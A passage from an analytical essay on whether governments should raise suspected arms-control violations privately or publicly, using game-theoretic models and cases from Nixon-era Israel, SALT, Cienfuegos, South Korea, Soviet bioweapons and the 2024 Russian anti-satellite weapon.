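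The wish for secrecy also weakened the American bargaining position, because a government that is hiding a violation has trouble punishing it openly. If Nixon withheld the Phantoms and Israel complained in public, he would have to explain why. An honest explanation would reveal the weapons. Without one, the administration would be in an "indefensible position", according to a passage quoted in Israel365 News' *Declassified Nixon-era Documents Show US Eager to Curb Israeli Nuclear Ambitions*.

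Nixon decided that Washington could tolerate an undeclared Israeli bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). Carnegie and Carson date the lasting agreement to Prime Minister Golda Meir's visit in September 1969, although The Washington Times (2009) notes that no single document describes it. In essence, Israel would keep its weapons secret, and the United States would stop pressing it to give them up.

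In slides from 2014, Carnegie and Carson said the policy had worked and there were no major leaks until the 1980s. But their published article cites a *New York Times* report of July 1970 that American officials assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. Officials had expected such stories, but hoped enough doubt would remain to delay other countries' weapons by at least five to ten years.

No Arab government has openly acquired a nuclear weapon, which is consistent with American silence having worked. But Iraq and Libya both began seeking one at about this time. Carnegie and Carson attribute Libya's effort largely to Muammar Gaddafi's wish to improve his image at home. American silence had not removed Iraq's fear of Israel and Iran, and American analysts wrote in 1989 that this fear would keep the government from giving up.

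### When silence stops reassuring

A government's silence is less reassuring if other states know it hides violations. In the earlier example, B breaks the rule if it thinks the chance of a secret breach is above one third. Suppose that in 40 of every 100 such situations, A wants the weapon badly enough to build it in secret. If E hides all 40 programs, B learns nothing from E's silence, so it puts the chance of cheating at 40% and breaks the rule.

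Now suppose E has enough leverage to stop half of those programs, and publicizes the ones it can stop. B hears nothing in the other 80 situations, and A is cheating in only 20 of them. The chance of cheating is now 25%, so B complies. By exposing the violations it can stop, a country thus makes its silence about the others more reassuring. If E always had to publish, silence would mean that A was complying. But E would then have to expose the 20 programs it could not stop, and B would arm in response.

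With the same payoffs, the game can also end with B assuming the worst whenever it hears nothing. E then gains nothing by hiding a breach from B, so it publicizes the breach. Carnegie and Carson set this outcome aside because, oddly, A breaks the rule just so that B can watch it return to compliance. Real states have easier ways to prove their innocence, such as inviting inspectors.

Carnegie and Carson expect concealment to stop working if a government relies on it repeatedly. In an extension they sketch but do not solve, B picks up hints about A from other sources in each round and eventually stops trusting E's silence. E cannot easily prevent this by promising to reveal everything, since it would be tempted to break the promise as soon as it found a program it could not stop.

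Iraq may be a real example. In the 1980s American intelligence noticed signs of the revived weapons program that the IAEA's inspectors missed, and American leaders kept quiet about them. Carnegie and Carson suggest that fear of the damage from such concealment helped prompt the agency's reforms after the 1991 war. They offer this as a plausible interpretation, but it is hard to test because the inspectors' failure was reason enough for reform.

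A leader can also spread pessimism deliberately. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *Reckless Rhetoric* that leaders who dislike a set of rules may draw attention to violations of them. They compared President Trump's statements about trade with those of earlier presidents and found that Trump encouraged the belief that foreign countries were discriminating, although there were fewer actual violations. An accusation may therefore harm a treaty more if the accusing government wants to be rid of the treaty than if it wants to keep it.

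### Accusations from friends and rivals

In Carnegie and Carson's game, publicity can bring A back into compliance but can never make it more stubborn. Research on human rights suggests that publicity often does make the accused government more stubborn. Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that public criticism by an adversary is often counterproductive. Keen (2025), in a review with the same title, gives the reasons. An adversary may have little leverage and may look hypocritical or self-interested, and the accused government can win support at home by defying it.

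Terman quotes a Ugandan journalist who believed that President Museveni signed a 2014 law against homosexuality because President Obama had threatened him in public. Terman's survey experiments are firmer evidence than one observer's opinion, though they concern citizens rather than governments. Americans in these surveys largely supported international criticism of human rights abuses unless it was aimed at the United States, and criticism of the United States made them less willing to campaign for human rights. Snyder (2019) offers a psychological explanation in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, arguing that people easily take shaming by outsiders as contempt and react with anger, denial or evasion.

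These findings apply only partly to arms control. In the CISAC interview *State shaming often ineffective*, Terman says that shaming fails when the target does not accept the rule. A state accused of breaking a treaty has usually signed it, so it is more likely to deny the facts than to reject the rule. Its accuser may also have sanctions or new weapons to back up the charge. But the accused state's leaders still have to worry about appearing to surrender to a rival.

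The governments with the most influence are often the least willing to speak out. As an essay in Public Seminar explains, shaming a rival harms a government less, and benefits it more, than shaming a friend. But *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), a study of countries' reviews of one another at the United Nations, finds that states are more willing to punish their partners for some violations than for others, and attributes the difference to how sensitive the subject is for the accused.

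Keen agrees with much of Terman's argument but warns that quiet engagement can become complicity, as Keen thinks it did when Western governments dealt with Sri Lanka in 2008 and 2009. Keen also studied Sudan's famine in the late 1980s, where reluctance to criticize the government was very damaging and belated public exposure helped end the famine. Sudan afterward moved away from its Western partners, who lost influence there.

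In the late 1970s, the United States openly pressed Argentina and Brazil over their nuclear programs, and both resisted on nationalist grounds. Some historians whom Carnegie and Carson cite think the publicity led Argentina to expand its nuclear work. The publicity also angered both countries so much that they began to cooperate with each other, which may have made a nuclear race between them less likely.

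The game also doesn't allow private pressure on A, so A keeps its weapons if E hides a breach. Real governments can conceal a program from third states and still demand that it stop. In 1975 Brazil secretly agreed to cancel its order for German reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, in return for American arms and security guarantees. Brazil withdrew after the deal leaked to the American press.

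## When does raising the matter in private work?

A government that receives a private complaint can stop the forbidden work without appearing to confess. Privacy therefore helps most when the suspected state's leaders care more about their standing than about the project.

A private conversation may also show that nobody has broken the treaty, because some of the facts that make a weapon legal are invisible from outside. In the 1980s the Reagan administration checked each test of its space-based missile defenses against a classified set of internal rules, which often concerned design features such as limits on power. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think the administration applied these rules conscientiously. But no Soviet lawyer had seen them, and Washington would probably have rejected Soviet tests defended in the same way.

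The detecting state can still go public later, and the suspected state knows it. Exposure is a stronger threat before anyone carries it out, since a government that has already been embarrassed gains less by giving way. But if publishing the evidence would make the detecting state lose its best source, or wreck another negotiation it cares about, the suspected state may guess that the evidence will stay secret.

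### Private and public threats

The case for open threats comes from research on international crises. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest in which each leader keeps choosing whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers political damage at home, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Bluffing leaders have reason to avoid this damage, so a leader who keeps escalating in public is probably serious. Backing down from a private threat does no such damage, so it is easier to bluff in private.

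*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) adds a second audience, the domestic audience of the state that receives the threat. If the threat is public, that state's leaders also suffer politically for giving way. A private threat is less believable but spares them that harm, and in Kurizaki's model it can be just as effective as a fully credible public one. Kurizaki illustrates this with the dispute over Alaska's boundary with Canada, in which President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British leaders know that he was prepared to impose his own line.

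Some simple algebra, not taken from Kurizaki, shows the tradeoff. Suppose the suspected state values the forbidden project at V, would lose L if the detecting state carried out its threat, and puts the chance of that at q. It will give way in private if qL is greater than V. If giving way in public also brings a humiliation it values at a loss of h, it will do so only if qL is greater than V + h. With the made-up values V = 4, L = 10 and h = 3, q must be above 40% for a private threat to work and above 70% for a public one. If going public raised q from 50% to 65%, a threat that would have worked in private would therefore fail. Publicity makes giving way more attractive only if it raises q by more than h/L, which here is 30 percentage points.

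A private threat can be believable without audience costs. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that any threat may damage relations on other subjects. A government that cares little about the matter will avoid that risk, so even a private threat is some evidence that the government making it cares. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024) cites Anne Sartori's related argument that governments want to keep a reputation for meaning what they say in negotiations.

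The advantage of open threats is probably smaller in practice than in Fearon's model. Clear examples of leaders incurring audience costs in crises since 1945 are rare, partly because leaders avoid threats that would commit them unambiguously. Humiliation also matters to many autocrats, since colleagues in the ruling elite may punish a leader who looks weak. These models are about the risk of war, where the issue is whether the threatening state will fight, whereas in a compliance dispute the facts may be in doubt as well.

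### Why states break treaties

How much private talks can achieve also depends on why states break treaties. Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom violate treaties willfully. More often, they say, the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the required changes take time. After the Soviet Union broke up, for example, some of its successors may have lacked the technical knowledge or money to destroy the weapons covered by its treaties. Punishing a state for any of these problems would do little good, but discussion, technical help and more openness might solve them.

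Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to comply with treaties. They concede that nobody can prove this, but adopt the assumption because it is useful for studying how to improve compliance. They also consider almost all the American charges that Moscow violated arms control agreements contestable, with the Krasnoyarsk radar the exception. But a charge can be contestable because the accused state deliberately chose an activity near the edge of the rule, which Chayes and Chayes acknowledge both superpowers sometimes did.

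Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only show that governments sign easy treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, and one should check this before concluding that rehearsals are useless. Downs et al. measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

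In one model, two countries would each have 100% tariffs without a treaty, and each is tempted to cheat on an agreement to lower them. A 5% cut holds if cheating leads to two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit as the cuts get deeper.

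Arms control gives this argument some support. The American–Soviet agreement of 1972 on offensive missiles largely froze land-based launchers at existing levels, so keeping it was fairly easy. The naval limits of the 1920s were more ambitious, and states broke them often. Two American aircraft carriers came out at nearly 36,000 tons when the limit for such conversions was 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly. American officials knew of some Japanese violations or suspected them, but domestic politics inhibited a response. (One of the ships that Downs and colleagues list, the huge battleship *Yamato*, is a poor example, because Japan began building it after the treaty limits had lapsed.)

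The evidence on deep treaties is thin. The agreements that sharply cut American and Soviet missiles at the end of the Cold War had no formal penalties, yet both countries carried out most of the cuts. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was changing so much that the Soviet Union's earlier behavior is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties.

Their argument supports penalties more than it supports publicity. In the Kissinger years, Washington linked concessions on one subject to Soviet conduct on another. They count this as enforcement, and a government can make such links in private. A state that detects a possible violation also rarely knows at first whether it is a misunderstanding or a deliberate breach. Raising the matter privately is a fairly easy way to find out, because a state that misread the rule has little reason to continue once it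 learns of the mistake.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The longest record of private complaints comes from the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty commission for the two 1972 agreements known together as SALT I. The American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and the commission's regulations barred it from publishing its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed.

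In September 1979 the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, and a former commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, described the commission's work at a secret hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which the Senate published that November as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*. Buchheim said that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in a confidential meeting, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to the same charge in public. Graybeal said that, while negotiating the secrecy rule, the American side had made clear that neither commissioner could veto a government's decision to publish.

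Graybeal listed eight American complaints and five Soviet ones. The outcomes of the main complaints appear in the hearing record, in Chayes and Chayes, and in a Pentagon paper attached to a 1976 White House memorandum, Connor's *SALT Compliance*. SALT II, the follow-on treaty of 1979, settled several of them, but the Senate never approved it.

| Complaint | Reply | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
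| American: the Soviet Union was building extra missile silos | They were launch-control bunkers | American intelligence came to agree, and Washington closed the matter in 1977 |
| American: an air defense radar, the SA-5, was tracking ballistic missiles | The radar was only taking measurements for the test range | The activity stopped |
| American: the Soviet Union was hiding more of its missile work | None of it broke the agreements | The concealment stopped growing |
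| American: the new SS-19 missile was too big to count as "light" | The agreement contained no such size limit | SALT II defined the limit |
| American: the Soviet Union was late in dismantling old launchers | It admitted the delay | It caught up |
| Soviet: shelters hid work on American missile silos | They protected the work from the weather | SALT II banned shelters that impeded verification |
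| Soviet: the United States had not dismantled 177 retired launchers | It had retired them before the agreement | SALT II exempted them |

The late dismantling of Soviet missile launchers was the only clear violation Graybeal could recall. The Soviet Union had to dismantle older launchers on land within four months of sending new missile submarines to sea, and in 1976 it missed the deadline for about 41 launchers. Soviet officials admitted the delay before the Americans could raise it. They promised to catch up by a set date and agreed to send no more such submarines on sea trials until then. An intelligence official at the hearing thought only the top leadership could have authorized such an admission, which would have been harder to make in public.

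The SA-5 radar case was potentially more serious because the work might have been a first step toward turning an air defense system into a forbidden missile defense. American intelligence detected suspicious signals during missile tests in 1973 and 1974. The United States raised the issue in February 1975 and detected no such activity after the end of that month. Graybeal said the delegation had managed this without revealing its sources.

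The timing suggests that the complaint worked, but the Soviet Union may have finished its measurements. According to the paper that Connor forwarded, the Soviet Union had other radars suitable for the job, and the sudden halt was a sign that the activity had at least circumvented the treaty. If the complaint did work, the United States ended an activity that worried it without having to prove what the activity was for.

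The SS-19 case shows that the commission could not use private persuasion to secure a limit that the negotiators had failed to obtain. During the SALT I talks, the Soviet Union refused a numerical limit on the size of light missiles, so the United States announced its own definition. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was about 50% larger in volume than the missile it replaced but broke no agreed rule.

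Buchheim told the senators that in every case the Soviet Union had stopped the practice or new information had removed American concerns. Both witnesses had helped run the commission, and the administration was then seeking Senate approval of SALT II, so they had reason to present the commission's record favorably. Most of the complaints also concerned agreements that, on Downs and colleagues' argument, demanded little. The record is better evidence that private talks can settle ambiguities than that they can stop a state from pursuing something it badly wants.

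The Pentagon paper called restricting access to the facts "somewhat self-defeating", because it may have encouraged rumors and false allegations at home. In late 1975, for example, an American warning satellite detected flashes that might have come from Soviet lasers aimed at it. The press reported the story, but analysts concluded that the flashes probably came from fires along broken gas pipelines.

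Former defense secretary Melvin Laird then accused the Soviet Union in *Reader's Digest* of repeated and flagrant violations. To answer Laird and other critics, the administration published information drawn largely from the commission's secret proceedings, according to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press report in the CIA's files. Soviet delegates had already complained about leaks in 1975. A government that relies on confidential talks may thus have to disclose some of their results to keep political support for them.

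The commission lost much of its importance in the 1980s. In *Arms Control Discourse*, Everard describes it as particularly active under President Carter and heavily downplayed during President Reagan's first term, from 1981 to 1985. Everard adds that press allegations of Soviet cheating further limited the commission's ability to resolve them. The two governments still met there, but a delegation has less reason to explain itself candidly if it expects the other side to use the explanation in public. Worsening relations and harder disputes would also have reduced what the commission could settle, so publicity alone cannot explain its decline.

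### Cienfuegos, 1970

Governments have also dealt with suspected violations privately without a treaty commission. In September 1970, photographs from American U-2 aircraft showed new buildings at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast, where Soviet ships had just brought equipment for servicing nuclear submarines. A base for missile submarines would have contradicted the understanding that ended the Cuban missile crisis, under which the Soviet Union kept offensive weapons out of Cuba and the United States promised not to invade. The two governments had never made this understanding a treaty, so they could easily disagree about what it covered.

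President Nixon wanted to keep the discovery quiet until after a trip to Europe, but a Pentagon spokesman gave reporters the details on 25 September. Kissinger met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that evening and made clear that the United States would not accept a base. He added that Washington had deliberately avoided saying that one existed so that Moscow could withdraw gracefully.

On 6 October Dobrynin delivered a reply that reaffirmed the understanding and denied that the Soviet Union was building a base. The submarine support ship left Cienfuegos within days, and no permanent submarine base followed.

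Moscow could retreat without contradicting itself, because it had never announced a base and the White House had not formally accused it of building one. After the crisis over Cuba eight years earlier, it also had little doubt that the United States could turn this dispute into another. The case is not a clean test of private diplomacy, because the press reports may have helped by showing that the American government would soon be under pressure to act. The settlement was also incomplete, as Soviet submarines and support ships kept visiting Cuban ports and testing what Washington would tolerate.

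### South Korea, 1975–76

By early 1975 American officials had concluded that South Korea had begun developing nuclear weapons. The withdrawal of some American troops and the collapse of South Vietnam made its president, Park Chung Hee, doubt that American protection would last. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty that April but still planned to buy a French reprocessing plant to obtain plutonium.

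The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked the South Korean government to cancel the plant, and it refused. American officials then tied the plant to financing for a nuclear power reactor that South Korea wanted, and warned that the wider security relationship was in danger. South Korea depended on that relationship, which included about 40,000 American troops on its territory. Canada, which was also selling South Korea a reactor, applied pressure too, and France was willing to let the contract be cancelled.

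South Korea canceled the plant in January 1976 and suspended its weapons program by the end of that year. Because it had always described the plant as part of a civilian energy program, it could drop the purchase without admitting to anything. The United States made no official public accusation and delivered the threats that mattered privately. News of the pressure soon leaked to the press, however, and Carnegie and Carson count the case as one of publicity.

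The first request failed and the later ones succeeded, mainly because refusing had come to carry more serious consequences. The evidence had not changed much in between. Few states that detect a suspected violation have as much power over the suspected state as the United States had over South Korea. Even this success did not remove South Korea's underlying interest. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

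### Soviet biological weapons from 1990

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspectors. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a huge secret Soviet program, much of it run through a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint demarche in Moscow in May 1990. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher then raised the subject with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

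Soviet officials denied that they had an offensive biological weapons program. They let an American and British team visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts evaded questions and restricted access, and the visitors left more convinced that the program was real. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russian President Boris Yeltsin made the first official admission of the program and ordered an end to it.

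That September the three governments agreed on further visits. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to the other two, and the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s. The State Department has continued to accuse Russia of violating the convention.

Bush and Thatcher had good reasons for discretion. They were negotiating with Gorbachev over German unification and cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons, and a scandal might have weakened him or turned the Senate against the new treaties. But these reasons also made exposure a weak threat, since exposure would have damaged things the two leaders wanted. Soviet officials who wanted to keep the program could reasonably expect the talks to continue however they responded.

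Backing down was also harder than at Cienfuegos. The Soviet Union could move a ship quickly and without explanation, but closing a program with tens of thousands of employees would have meant admitting that it had broken the convention for most of the time the convention had been in force. The laboratories could also do much of their forbidden work in buildings that looked civilian, so outsiders would have found it hard to check a promise to stop.

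Publicity might not have done better. In 1980 the United States publicly asked about an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which later proved to have come from a military laboratory. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat and maintained this for more than a decade. The private approach at least got foreign experts into four of the sites, and what they saw may have made denial harder for Yeltsin's government, though nobody can separate that effect from the effect of the Soviet collapse.

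### How to tell that private talks are failing

A state that wants to continue a violation can use private talks to gain time. Some delay is innocent, because officials may have to ask a secretive military what it is doing. The detecting state can limit the damage from delay by deciding beforehand what change it expects, by what date, and what it will do if nothing happens. In South Korea's case, that next step was a threat to the reactor financing, which was serious enough to matter but much milder than ending the alliance.

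Continued activity is the most useful warning that a state is stalling, as long as the activity is visible. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that the suspected state will give way or stall. There is an 80% chance that satellites will show work stopping within three months if the state is giving way, and a 20% chance if it is stalling. If the work has not stopped after three months, the chance that the state is giving way falls from 50% to 20%. Satellite images of a biological laboratory may look much the same in either case, which would leave the chance at 50% after three months. The government would then learn more by asking for a visit than by waiting.

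Demands for the source of the evidence are harder to interpret, because they could come from an innocent government that cannot answer a vague charge or a guilty one that wants to know how it was caught. Graybeal warned against letting Soviet delegates use the commission to learn how American intelligence worked and how well. A reasonable compromise is to identify the place and the activity but not how they were observed. An innocent government can then explain the activity or offer access. A government that offers nothing and keeps asking how the accuser knows is probably more interested in the source than in resolving the dispute.

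Private approaches also failed when American officials warned Pakistan's ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, about the country's nuclear program, and when they first raised the 9M729 missile with Russia. Both governments kept offering reassurances or denials while continuing the work.

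## How do domestic politics, law and allies limit the choice?

A government may be unable to keep to the time it sets for private talks. A law may require it to report what it knows, a legislator may announce the suspicion first, or an ally that supplied part of the evidence may refuse to let it speak publicly.

### The yearly report to Congress

Section 2593a of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the President to report to several congressional committees by 15 April each year on how well the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The secretary of state prepares the report, and the head of the intelligence agencies must concur. If another country's compliance is in question, the report must describe each significant issue, what the government has done and plans to do about it with that country, any damage to American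 security, and possible remedies.

The report must be unclassified but may have classified annexes. Officials have to identify every compliance question in unclassified form "to the maximum extent practicable", but they can keep the intelligence behind it in the annexes. For example, they can disclose a dispute about a missile without mentioning the intercepted call that started it. If even naming the missile would expose a source, they can argue that unclassified disclosure is not "practicable" and that only the committees should read about it.

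This duty sets a rough deadline for private diplomacy. According to the introduction to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023), the reports mainly cover the previous calendar year. Diplomats may therefore have about 15 months to resolve a suspicion that arises in January, but only about four for one that arises in December. They can warn the suspected state that an unresolved question will go into the next report. The threat is fairly believable because the law requires them to report it.

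Once an accusation has appeared in one report, it is difficult to drop quietly. Officials must keep discussing the issue in later reports until they have told Congress in detail how it was resolved. If two reports in a row find that a country is not fully keeping its nonproliferation commitments to the United States, the second must assess what would compensate for the violations.

Congress has added faster procedures for serious cases. A 2014 law applies when the defense secretary has substantial reason to believe that a new foreign activity threatens national security and may break a treaty. The defense secretary must then tell the President, who refers the matter to the secretary of state. Congress must receive an assessment within 60 days of that referral. These steps don't have to be public, but they increase the number of people who know about the suspected violation.

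The April deadline is not firm. The report that first accused Russia of testing the missile later identified as the 9M729 came out in July 2014, about three months late. In 2015 Congress created a fallback that requires the Director of National Intelligence to submit a separate assessment by 15 June if the President misses the April date.

A reporting duty can also discourage officials from reaching a conclusion, especially when another law attaches a penalty to it, as the Pressler and Solarz amendments of 1985 did for aid to Pakistan.

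### Who gains from an accusation

Evidence of cheating helps a treaty's opponents, so its supporters benefit when that evidence is in doubt. In March 1975 President Ford and his advisers discussed how to answer Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of the SALT agreements, who was holding hearings on Soviet compliance. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1975), Kissinger said Jackson was using loopholes in the first agreement to build a case against the next one, which Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had outlined at Vladivostok.

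Ford suggested that the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, testify that the disputed Soviet activities were ambiguities and that the United States could handle them. Schlesinger agreed, although he thought Soviet concealment violated the spirit of the agreement. The CIA's director, William Colby, had just described the tests of the SA-5 radar as the closest thing to a technical violation. The evidence was uncertain enough to make "ambiguity" a defensible word, but it was also the word that best protected the negotiations.

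Jackson and the administration also disagreed about the burden of proof. American analysts had always believed that the Soviet Union's unusual new silos were launch-control bunkers. Jackson did not contest this, but asked how the government could prove that nobody would ever put missiles in them. Colby admitted that it could not. When evidence neither proves a violation nor rules one out, both supporters and opponents of a treaty can truthfully cite it in their favor.

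The officials knew they judged their own side more leniently. Kissinger was uneasy about the shelters over American missile silos and said that if the Soviet Union had built them, "all hell would break loose".

Later administrations published compliance information for political reasons. In February 1978 the Carter administration gave the Senate a summary of alleged Soviet violations to allay critics' fears, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. In 2020 the Trump administration had the opposite incentive because it was abandoning several arms control commitments. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* complained that the State Department gave little evidence for its accusations that year.

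Listeners who know about these incentives will discount what each side says. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that a treaty partner is cheating. An opponent of the treaty would allege cheating 90% of the time if it were happening and 60% of the time if it were not, so hearing the allegation raises the senator's estimate only to 39%. A supporter would allege cheating 50% of the time if it were happening and 5% of the time if it were not, so the same allegation from a supporter raises the estimate to 81%.

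### Kissinger and the "hold" items

Critics accused Kissinger of keeping evidence of Soviet cheating from people who needed it. The Pike Committee, a House committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975, documented the charge in detail. According to a CIA record, a member of Kissinger's staff told the agency in October 1972 that Kissinger wanted to avoid any written judgment that the Soviet Union had violated the SALT agreements. The staff member said the CIA's director should send Kissinger a memorandum if he suspected a violation.

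The CIA also put sensitive reports on "hold", which kept them out of its normal publications until Kissinger or his representative released them. The committee learned of 12 such items. The longest hold for which it gave dates ran from late June to 17 December 1974. In July 1973 a CIA official noted that Sidney Graybeal and U. Alexis Johnson, who dealt with the Soviet delegates in Geneva, had not heard about one set of findings. If the secrecy was meant to help private diplomacy, it defeated its purpose, because Graybeal and Johnson could not raise findings they did not know about.

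Officials defended the holds as a way to prevent leaks and allow time for checking. William Hyland, who had worked for Kissinger, testified that American negotiating positions had appeared in the press before the Soviet delegates heard them. On 9 December 1975 Kissinger told reporters that every compliance issue had gone to the Verification Panel, a group of senior officials, and that no hold had lasted more than two months. The committee's list of dates shows that at least one lasted longer. The committee also found that held reports routinely went only to Kissinger, the secretary of defense and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which left out several members of the panel.

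Other documents are more favorable to Kissinger. CIA notes attached to a White House memorandum by Marsh and Hyland (1975) show that in October 1972 the agency's own director wanted to keep findings within the CIA until they were ready for release. One item, held for about seven weeks in 1973, concerned unusual Soviet silos. These were probably the ones that turned out to be launch-control bunkers, and if so, an early accusation would have been wrong.

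The evidence supports the charge that Kissinger restricted intelligence for months and then understated how long, but it does not show that he hid a proven violation. Critics made that stronger charge about 12 years after the 1972 agreements, alleging that he had known of an intercepted message revealing a Soviet plan to violate them. His spokesman called the allegation "a malicious untruth", according to *Kissinger Allegedly Withheld Soviet Plan to Violate SALT I*, a press report in the CIA's files.

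### The Soviet brigade in Cuba, 1979

In the summer of 1979, while the Senate was considering SALT II, suspicions about Soviet troops in Cuba became public before American analysts understood them. Oberdorfer (1979) reconstructed the events in the *Washington Post* article *Cuban Crisis Mishandled, Insiders and Outsiders Agree*. On 12 July the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported signs of a Soviet brigade separate from the known military advisers. Five days later Senator Richard Stone of Florida, acting on a tip from an aide, asked about such a force at a hearing on the treaty.

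The defense secretary and the intelligence chiefs quickly drafted a statement for the committee's leaders to issue. It denied any evidence of a substantial increase in the Soviet military presence. Two days later the CIA concluded that a brigade headquarters existed. The denial may have been literally true, because the unit could have been there for years, but officials kept repeating it after they knew more. Some intelligence professionals considered this close to lying and wanted the public to know the real situation.

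In August satellites photographed the troops on exercise with tanks and artillery, and analysts began calling the unit a "Soviet combat brigade", adding "combat" only to distinguish it from a training unit. On 30 August the magazine *Aviation Week* told officials that it was about to print the story. This was a bluff, but the officials believed it and hurriedly telephoned eight senior members of Congress.

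One of the eight was Frank Church, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who faced a difficult reelection. Church called reporters to his home in Idaho, announced the discovery and demanded that the troops leave. Jackson had been expected to oppose SALT II, but Church was its formal sponsor. The treaty was in serious trouble once Church said, as Time's *The Storm over Cuba* reported, that the Senate was unlikely to approve it while the brigade remained.

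The administration then committed itself publicly before negotiating. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and President Carter called the status quo unacceptable. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, was in Moscow, where his parents were dying. When he returned, he said the force was a training center that had been in Cuba since 1962. He asked whether it threatened the United States or violated any earlier understanding, and American officials said it did neither.

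The CIA could not disprove the Soviet account. In *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter*, Turner admitted that the agency did not know when the unit had arrived and had no direct evidence of its mission. The United States had therefore publicly demanded a change to a deployment that was not a violation and might have been 17 years old. Soviet leaders had been able to withdraw a ship from Cienfuegos in 1970 without explanation, but now any withdrawal would have looked like surrender. On 1 October Carter announced mostly symbolic measures, and the brigade stayed.

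It is harder to say how much this damaged SALT II. The brigade certainly delayed the treaty, because the Senate committee interrupted its hearings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As in ‘79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings*. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December then ended any chance of approval. But the Senate might have rejected the treaty even without the delay. Hardliners had already been turning American opinion against Moscow for years, according to the National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America*.

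### The Russian anti-satellite weapon, 2024

On 14 February 2024 Representative Mike Turner, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, warned of a "serious national security threat" and urged President Biden to declassify everything about it. He did not say what the threat was, but reporters soon learned that it involved a Russian weapon for destroying satellites, possibly a nuclear one. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans putting nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them, so Russia would not break it until it deployed one.

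Turner's statement upset the administration's plans. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had already arranged to brief congressional leaders privately the next day, Daily Sabah reported. Intelligence officials had judged that engaging privately first could have been more effective, a White House spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russia has obtained a ‘troubling’ emerging anti-satellite weapon, the White House says* (2024). Intelligence agencies also worried about broad declassification, according to Newsday.

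Turner wanted Congress, the administration and American allies to be able to discuss a response openly, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House* (2024). In June 2024 he argued that intelligence has no value unless a government uses it to affect the outcome, according to SpaceNews' *House Intelligence chair blasts White House over Russia’s space nuke threat* (2024). He overlooked private uses of intelligence, such as the complaint about the SA-5 radar. But the United States had known about the Russian program for months, if not years, so he had some reason to doubt that the administration was in a hurry.

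The administration confirmed the story in stages, at first declining to say whether the weapon was nuclear. In April Russia vetoed a United Nations resolution on nuclear weapons in space. By the beginning of May a Pentagon official, John Plumb, had told Congress that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Biden Administration Official Publicly Acknowledges to Chairman Turner That Russia Is Developing* (2024). Nobody can know whether private talks would have worked better, but the administration lost the chance to try them first.

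In both 1979 and 2024, a single legislator ended the secrecy. A government that prefers private talks should therefore prepare a public statement before they begin, including a plain account of what its analysts do not know. Such a statement might have kept the word "combat" out of the headlines in 1979.

### Allies

A government might not be free to publish all the evidence it holds. Intelligence services usually share material on the condition that the recipient will not pass it on or publish it without the supplier's consent. This is reasonable, since the supplier bears the loss if its source disappears. Suppose an American satellite photographs a missile launcher, and an ally's listening post records how far the missile flew. The United States can publish the photograph, but the missile is illegal because of its range, and only the ally can agree to release the recording that shows it.

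The ally may refuse because the listening post also collects intelligence on more important subjects. The United States can then ask for vaguer wording, look for its own evidence of the range, or make a weaker public case. It can also propose that the two governments approach the suspected violator together, as the United States and Britain did in 1990 over Soviet biological weapons. This gives the ally some control over what they reveal.

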